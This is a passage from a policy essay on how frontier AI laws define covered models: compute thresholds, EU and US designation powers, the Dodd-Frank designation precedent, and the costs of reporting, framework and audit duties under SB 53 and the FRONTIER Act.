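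Both versions depend on developers reporting each part of their compute separately, which would add little work because they have to calculate the parts anyway. The agency would see only models above the threshold, so it could miss a technique that mattered mainly for smaller models.

A new rule should apply only to training runs that begin after it takes effect. The act should also specify how to treat uncertain estimates. A reporting law could most simply require a report whenever the upper end of the developer's estimate exceeds the threshold, since an unnecessary report is a small burden. A law that requires approval before release would need a narrower margin.

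## Designating models below the threshold

Even a careful counting rule misses a model that became very capable with unusually few operations. Designation can bring such a model under the law without changing the threshold. An official examines the model, finds it as capable as those above the threshold, and declares it covered. SB 1047's equivalence test was meant to do the same, but it left developers to judge their own models.

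The European Commission can designate AI models below the threshold, and a US executive order of June 2026 created a similar power for a voluntary review program. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not let any official designate a model. The US precedent with the longest record is in finance, where regulators designated four companies and later lost or withdrew every designation.

### The EU procedure

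The EU AI Act can also apply to models below its 10^25 FLOP threshold. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The Commission can start the procedure itself or respond to a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert, with facts and reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider and test the model. The designation clause refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, but this should matter little because the Commission could use the evidence from an alert about the Article 51 conditions to start the procedure itself.

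Some providers should notify the European Commission without waiting for an alert. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notification deadline applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute its provider used. The Commission may designate such a model if it learns that the provider failed to report it. But the act sets no test score for deciding whether a model matches the best ones, so a provider could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

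The Commission bases a designation on seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists in full:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
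- results on capability tests, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria. An efficient model may look unremarkable on the first three, so the case for designating it would rest mainly on test results. The last two measure popularity, and because Article 51 refers to "impact" as well as capabilities, the Commission could arguably designate a widely used model that is much less capable than the best ones. Such a designation would go beyond correcting for better algorithms. It would also be hard for companies to plan for, since they cannot know before training how popular a model will be.

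Article 52 doesn't mention a provider's right to be heard before the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone that right before an EU body takes an individual measure against them. The provider can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation.

Six months after a designation, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This interval is reasonable for AI because the largest training runs more than double in size in six months, and a model that matched the best at the start of that period may be ordinary by the end.

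The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should become public, although the list can leave out trade secrets. The lack of cases isn't surprising, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August and most leading models cross the 10^25 threshold anyway. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would need to designate models much more often.

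### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets no compute threshold. It directs officials to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

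Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section describing this process authorizes mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews around August 1 and went through it with companies at the White House three days later, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a closed model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might meet the framework's definition and fail the order's test.

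The framework also excludes open models. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that this leaves out the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to the best American models. Those releases are among the models that most worry US officials.

Companies can't easily work out whether the test applies to them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold and the tests are classified, and that officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate." Some secrecy is probably unavoidable, because detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their systems. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a fully confidential process prevents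 outsiders from judging whether officials apply the rules consistently.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a nonprofit's lawsuit for the documents, filed on September 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages in a letter of October 30. One is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials seem to have been treating at least one model as covered five weeks before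 they finished the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances assess the models, while officials keep the final decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen that officials would update. The two proposals would work well together because companies would know from the public screen whether to expect a review, and an independent assessor would make it harder for officials to adjust the secret standard for a particular company.

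Events in June showed why consistency matters. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, ten days after the order, and that the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It reportedly received approval for a broad launch in July.

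The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, concludes that the voluntary program is in effect a licensing system, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government did not need a designation to use export controls, which are a separate power. Still, a developer that has seen a rival temporarily lose its product will find it hard to refuse a review. If officials treat that developer worse than a competitor, it has no published standard to cite, and the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

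### Four financial companies

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council a designation power with much stronger procedural protections. The act's $50 billion threshold applied only to banks, and the act set no automatic threshold for insurers and other nonbank financial companies. The Council could place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if it found that the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability.

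A designation needed the votes of two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. The members had to consider ten listed factors, such as debt and links to other large firms, and could add other factors related to risk. In 2012 the Council also adopted a numerical screen. It would look more closely at a company that had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt.

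The company received written notice of the proposed decision and the reasons for it, and could ask for a hearing. In an emergency, the Council could skip the advance notice and hold the hearing afterwards. The Council had to review each designation at least once a year, and the company could challenge it in court.

The Council designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential Financial that September, and MetLife in December 2014. The final stage of MetLife's review took 17 months. If an AI agency took that long to designate a model, the largest training runs would grow almost tenfold before it finished.

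MetLife sued, and on March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer canceled its designation. The Council's guidance had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The judge found that in MetLife's case the Council had assumed the distress and considered only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. She also found that the Council had not properly estimated the losses other firms would suffer, and that it should have considered what designation would cost MetLife.

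An AI agency could lose the same way if it published a standard for equivalent capability and then designated a model without applying it. The ruling also gives officials an unfortunate reason to publish vague criteria, since the Council lost partly because it had committed itself to a specific criterion. An agency would find it much harder to depart from Annex XIII, which lists seven factors without weighting them. Legislators who want consistent designations therefore have to require a specific standard in the act.

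The other three designations ended without a court ruling. GE Capital sold more than half its assets, and the Council released it in June 2016. After the administration changed in 2017, the Council released AIG that September and Prudential in October 2018. The government also dropped its appeal in the MetLife case. When the Council released Prudential, the Fed had not finished its capital rules for designated insurers, so the Council had spent years deciding which companies to cover before the main requirement existed.

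The Council does not appear to have designated another nonbank company under section 113 since 2014. It made designation harder in 2019 by requiring a cost-benefit analysis, then dropped that requirement in 2023, both without any change to the statute. A designation therefore seems to last only as long as officials support it, whereas the $50 billion threshold for banks stayed in place until Congress changed it.

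### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

Suppose one company trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a second company later matches it with 3 × 10^25. The second needs 3.3 times less compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the wait between the two models is:

ln(3.33) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.1 years

It is about six months at the tenfold rate that Epoch AI's author thinks most likely. Each set of rules would apply differently to the smaller model.

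| Rules | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No, and no official can designate it |
| EU, with the present 10^25 threshold | Yes, by presumption |
| EU, if the threshold rose to 10^26 | Yes if its capabilities match the best models, but the provider would have to notify or the Commission would have to find it |
| June 2026 executive order | Only if it is closed-source, officials find it capable enough, and the developer takes part |

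If a US law with a threshold of 10^26 operations let an agency designate models below it, the agency would first have to learn that such a model existed. Public test scores would help after release, and outside experts or employees could send warnings, but neither is reliable for a model that a company uses only internally. Requiring a short notice for every training run above 10^25 operations would work better. By Clark's estimate, adjusted for better chips, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations now costs about $9 million, so a one-page notice would add very little to the cost.

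The agency would then have to show that the two models are about equally capable. It should give them the same tools and the same amount of computing for each answer. Suppose it sets 200 hacking tasks, of which the larger model solves 120 and the smaller one 112. Their scores are 60 and 56 percent, and the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

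The gap of four percentage points is smaller than the standard error of about five, so the test doesn't show which model is better. It doesn't prove they are equal either, since a small test can miss a real difference. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points. The law would still have to specify how close the scores must be, such as 90 percent of the larger model's score, and the agency would have to check that the developer hadn't made its model underperform.

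The choice of comparison model matters even more. If the smaller model only has to match some model above 10^26, the test gets easier to meet each year as the earliest models above that line become ordinary, and designation could eventually reach hundreds of developers. If it has to match the most advanced models, as in the EU, few small models will qualify, but a model as dangerous as today's best could escape designation once better ones appear. SB 1047's test avoided ambiguity by fixing 2024 as the comparison year. The comparison needs to stay fixed if the law targets a constant level of danger and move if it targets the newest capabilities.

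Under the Council's timetable, a company had 30 days to request a hearing, the hearing followed within another 30, and the Council had 60 days after that to decide. A similar procedure for models could delay duties by 120 days, not counting the investigation before it. A developer might release the model and start replacing it in that time. A reporting law could reasonably require incident reports as soon as the agency sends its notice, and a safety plan only after the final decision. Designation comes too late for duties that apply before training, such as reporting a planned run, but the agency could apply them to the developer's next model.

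### Coverage, predictability and selective use

Designation works well for a few exceptional models. It would have suited GPT-5 if that model fell below the threshold, because the model was well known and its developer was already a large company. It works less well as a general way to keep up with improving algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to match the 10^26 model falls from 3 × 10^25 to about 6 × 10^24 during a procedure as long as MetLife's. By the time the agency had designated one model, many other developers could have built one as capable.

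The main drawback for developers is unpredictability, since a company can't know before training how well its model will do on a test, let alone how well a rival's will. A floor would limit this uncertainty. If the agency could never designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, most startups and universities would know they were exempt, as small banks do under the Fed's $100 billion limit.

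In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The definition would apply to every developer at once, so officials would have less opportunity to single out a company they disliked, but companies still would not know before training whether they were covered. A rule for a class of models is more predictable. Maldonado notes that New York's RAISE Act had such a rule for distilled models until the amendments of March 2026 removed it.

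If a legislature does want individual designations, it can copy protections from the Council. Requiring several agencies to vote makes it harder to act on a personal or political grudge than letting one official decide, and written reasons give a court something to review. Representative Trahan has argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned," as Nolan reports. The agency should also have to publish how many models it tested and how many it designated, even if the tests are secret. Otherwise nobody could tell whether it had passed over an equally capable model from a company it favored.

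An agency that had to designate ten models in a year would also have good reason to think the threshold was too high. The act could then require the agency to propose a lower one, or to ask the legislature for one if it had no power to lower the threshold itself.

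## The costs of covering too many developers or too few

If an agency keeps designating models below its threshold, the threshold is too high. How urgently it needs correcting depends on how much harm the error does. Defenders of fixed thresholds often argue that a crude one is acceptable in a reporting law, because a harmless developer above it only has to do some paperwork. Heim and Koessler similarly advise attaching light duties to a crude proxy.

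This argument is fairly convincing for harmless developers above the threshold. It does not address dangerous models below the threshold, and it depends on the duties staying light.

### What each duty costs

Frontier AI laws impose duties that require very different amounts of work. Notifying the government of a planned large training run requires the least, a few hours once per run. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments. Large developers already publish similar documents, so the extra work is probably modest.

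A developer with no incidents spends almost nothing on incident reports, but it still needs people who can recognize an incident and report it in time. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, and it requires developers to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

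A safety framework takes much more work. Under the July bill, a large developer must publish how it identifies catastrophic risks, secures its model weights, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model. It must then follow that framework and review it every year. An independent auditor checks its compliance annually, with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The very largest developers also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate and report at least every six months. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems.

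In 2024, Commerce estimated that quarterly reports would take each company about 333 hours a year. This appears to be the only official figure for the burden of frontier AI reporting. There seem to be no official or academic estimates for frameworks or audits, so claims that these duties impose low or ruinous costs are guesses.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to set its threshold low enough to cover 40 more developers, most or all of them harmless. Covering them is worthwhile if:

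developers × (burden on each + agency's reading cost) < chance of a disaster × share of disasters that reports prevent × damage

All figures in this example are illustrative except Commerce's 333 hours. The example assumes that an hour of work costs the company or the agency $200, and that reports let someone prevent one disaster in ten. A disaster is assumed to cost $1 billion, the property damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The last column gives the break-even point, the yearly chance of a disaster from any of the 40 developers at which the duty's expected benefit equals its cost.

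| Duty | Yearly cost per developer, including agency time | Cost for 40 developers | Break-even chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page notice | $3,000 (15 hours) | $120,000 | 0.12% |
| Quarterly reports | $80,000 (333 hours for the company, 67 for the agency) | $3.2 million | 3.2% |
| Published framework | $800,000 (4,000 hours) | $32 million | 32% |
| Outside audit | $2 million | $80 million | 80% |

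The notice is worth requiring even if the chance of a disaster is only about one in 800 a year. The audit is hard to justify for a group of mostly harmless companies. It would probably prevent more disasters than the notice, but even if it prevented half of them, the chance of a disaster would have to be at least 16 percent for the audit to be worth requiring.

The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the damage were $100 billion, every figure in the last column would fall by a factor of 100, and the audit would pay for itself at a chance of 0.8 percent. People who expect AI disasters to be enormous can reasonably want audits for companies that others would exempt altogether. The two groups disagree about the damage and its probability, and better estimates of paperwork costs wouldn't settle that disagreement.

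The table also assumes that the agency can buy more staff time, but in practice an office with a fixed staff has to divide its time among all the developers that report. Five officials working 1,800 hours a year each could spend 600 hours on each of 15 developers, but only about 164 hours on each of 55. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse because the Under Secretary "shall review each report" that a developer submits about an incident or catastrophic risk, and the bill authorizes no money for the office. An agency free to choose which reports to read could cover more developers without neglecting the important ones.

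### Why light duties don't excuse a high number

Lighter duties reduce the burden of covering too many developers, but not the risk of covering too few. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the government learns nothing from its developer, however simple the reporting form is.

When duties are light, it therefore makes sense to set a low threshold. In the example, 40 extra notices cost $120,000 a year, which is trivial compared with even a small chance of missing a disaster. The argument that "it's only reporting" supports a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations much better than one of 10^26.

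As long as the duties cost developers little, a low compute threshold is also safer to leave without updates than a high one. The cost of covering harmless developers rises gradually, and the agency can count those developers, but it can't count the capable models that fall below the threshold.

### Revenue and spending tests

Legislators can reduce the cost of covering too many developers without changing the compute threshold. They can apply the duties that are cheap to comply with to every developer above the threshold, and the expensive ones only to wealthy companies.

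SB 53 uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have to publish a framework. The requirement applies only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup below that threshold that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, at about $21 million in 2027, won't need a framework, but it will have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report serious incidents.

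The FRONTIER Act's July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, combines revenue with spending and has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations. It owes transparency and incident reports.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must publish a framework, commission an annual audit and register with the government.
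- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It adds the licensed verification organization.

The spending test is demanding. If each training run of 10^26 operations costs $21 million, a company would need about 48 of them in three years to spend $1 billion on training compute alone, though salaries, security and failed experiments also count. A company's status is recalculated every month, so a fast-growing one would take on the heavier duties within months, without waiting for the next calendar year.

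The bill's lowest tier has no financial test, so it would include any startup that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses only on a handful of companies and not on startups, but that describes only the upper tiers.

Revenue alone is a poor measure of what an AI company can do. A laboratory can train a very large model with investors' money and sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have exempted such a laboratory completely because, as FPF notes, its definition of a frontier developer required more than $50 million in revenue. The threshold for large developers was $500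 million, according to a news report on ArcaMax.

The table applies these rules to four invented companies. The last column uses only one test, whether the company spends more than $1 billion a year on AI.

| Company | SB 53 | June 2026 draft | July FRONTIER Act | Spending only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales that spends $2 billion a year and has a model at 10^27 | Basic duties | None | Basic duties | Covered |
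| Retailer with $20 billion in sales that spends $100 million a year on AI and has one model at 1.1 × 10^26 | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Startup with $20 million in sales that spends $40 million a year and has one model at 1.1 × 10^26 | Basic duties | None | Basic duties | Not covered |
| The same startup, but with an equally capable model at 3 × 10^25 | None | None | None | Not covered |

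The July bill brought the laboratory without sales back under the law, but only in the lowest tier. A developer counts as large only if it meets both financial tests, so a company with no revenue stays out of that category however much it spends. This matters most if the laboratory keeps its model to itself, because it would then have to provide little beyond incident reports. Developers owe a transparency report only when they release a model to others, and only large developers have to send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use.

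Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue condition from the large tier. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI development can afford an audit, regardless of its revenue.

The spending test also has smaller problems. It counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company near the threshold moves closer to heavier duties when it tests its models more. The bill also counts spending by affiliates, but it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary." Read literally, that definition excludes a subsidiary that a company owns directly. A court might well read it more broadly. A draft statute by Ball, an AI policy writer, avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

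### Regulating companies instead of models

The last column of the table comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan. They would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, regardless of how much compute any particular model used. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

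They argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on compute used when the model runs. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An agency could keep updating the threshold, but training compute would still identify the important models less and less reliably. States might also count operations differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

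Some risks also come from the company rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's security systems, or a foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a test based directly on dangerous capabilities and reject it for now. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and one of the law's main purposes is to find out. Such a test would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

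Their claim that a company test would need fewer updates is plausible, but the dollar figure would still go out of date. The cost of leading training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold over three years, which is slower than the growth in compute but still fast. The better argument for a company test is that few organizations can raise $1 billion a year, and falling chip prices don't make raising it easier, though they do let more companies perform 10^26 operations.

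The obvious way for a company to evade a spending test is to divide its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labor law, and that such a split would be easy to spot at one of a few famous companies. This seems right if the statute defines affiliates properly.

Measuring the spending is harder. The same chips may serve customers during the day and train models at night, and the same engineers may work on both. Accountants need rules for dividing those costs, much as engineers need rules for which operations count toward a compute threshold, though accountants have more practice with theirs. Spending is also harder for outsiders to check, because a cloud provider can't see a customer's total research budget. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that compute was a useful measure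 while developers relied on ever larger training runs, because governments could follow the few companies involved and roughly predict what their next models would do. The paper also argues that this advantage is fading.

The most serious objection is that a company test misses a small developer with a dangerous model. The test does not cover the startup in the last row of the table, and neither does any compute threshold of 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers well behind the leaders, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those developers. They think a law for the leading companies would still be necessary, because the newest risks would appear at those companies first.

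SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already combine the model-based and company-based approaches, and Ball and Ramakrishnan call a hybrid of this kind a possible intermediate step. Its main weakness is that a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained one model above 10^26 operations, but the framework that the FRONTIER Act requires has to cover only its *frontier* models. If OpenAI trained a more capable model with fewer operations, as it may have done with GPT-5, the framework could leave that model out.

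Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered company to report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or using. This would cover efficient models from the largest developers without changing the threshold. Officials would also not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. This reporting duty looks like the most useful part of the proposal, and legislators could add it to a law that keeps its compute threshold.

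### Reports that contain trade secrets

A report that describes unreleased models or security measures creates a security risk in addition to the hours of work it takes. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer remove trade secrets from the public version but requires it to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary. One new office would then hold sensitive documents from every leading AI company, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

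Even if theft is unlikely, the expected loss from it could exceed the cost of the paperwork. If the reports together contained secrets worth $10 billion, and thieves had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing them each year, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, three times the cost of the quarterly reports in the earlier example. These figures are also illustrative.

This drawback arises mainly with the companies that the law is meant to cover, because their secrets are worth the most. It is therefore a reason to ask for less detail and protect it better, and only a weak reason to raise the threshold. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to incident and risk reports to staff who need them. It exempts the verification organizations' reports from public records requests, but not the unredacted transparency reports. Developers would have to rely on the Freedom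 of Information Act's general exemption for trade secrets to protect those.

### Heavier duties on the same definition

A legislature may accept a crude number for a reporting law and later use the same definition in a stricter law. Illinois copied the 10^26 figure and then required large developers to undergo independent audits, which California does not require. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

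The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations in a September letter asking Senate leaders for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups argued that transparency alone would not be enough.

When legislators pass a new act to impose heavier duties, they can correct the threshold too, but copying an existing definition is easier than negotiating a new one. That is how 10^26 got from an executive order into three state laws. Some duties can also become heavier without a new act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year, and could make them much stricter while the compute threshold stayed the same.

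The FRONTIER Act also attaches both light and heavy duties to one definition from the start. Its emergency orders apply to every frontier developer, including a startup in the lowest tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes.

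A startup with one product might not survive a 45-day suspension. But the threshold adds little to that risk, because the Secretary also has to make a finding about the particular model and defend it at a hearing if the developer asks for one. A harmless developer above the threshold should rarely face an order.

The danger is that the Secretary could not use this emergency power below the threshold. An Under Secretary who raised the threshold to spare companies some reports would also narrow the scope of the emergency orders. The bill would be safer if it defined the scope of the emergency power separately, based on the finding of imminent risk and perhaps a low compute floor to protect small projects.

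### Matching the threshold to the duty

A fixed threshold works well for requiring notices of training runs, transparency reports and incident reports, provided that it starts low. These duties place little burden on a harmless developer, and the agency can ignore most of what it receives if the statute allows. A threshold of 10^25 would be better than 10^26, and Congress could leave it unchanged for several years without much harm.

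A framework can also work with a fixed compute threshold if a spending test exempts smaller companies. That test needs occasional revision, since $1 billion will eventually be an ordinary budget for an AI company. The framework should cover all of a large developer's advanced models, including those below the compute threshold.

Audits and approval before release need a compute threshold that someone can raise or lower. They cost enough that covering dozens of harmless developers would be a serious waste, and a legislature that imposes them presumably thinks missing a dangerous model would be worse. If legislators won't let an agency lower the threshold for these duties, they should at least let it designate individual models, or commit to voting on the threshold every year or two.
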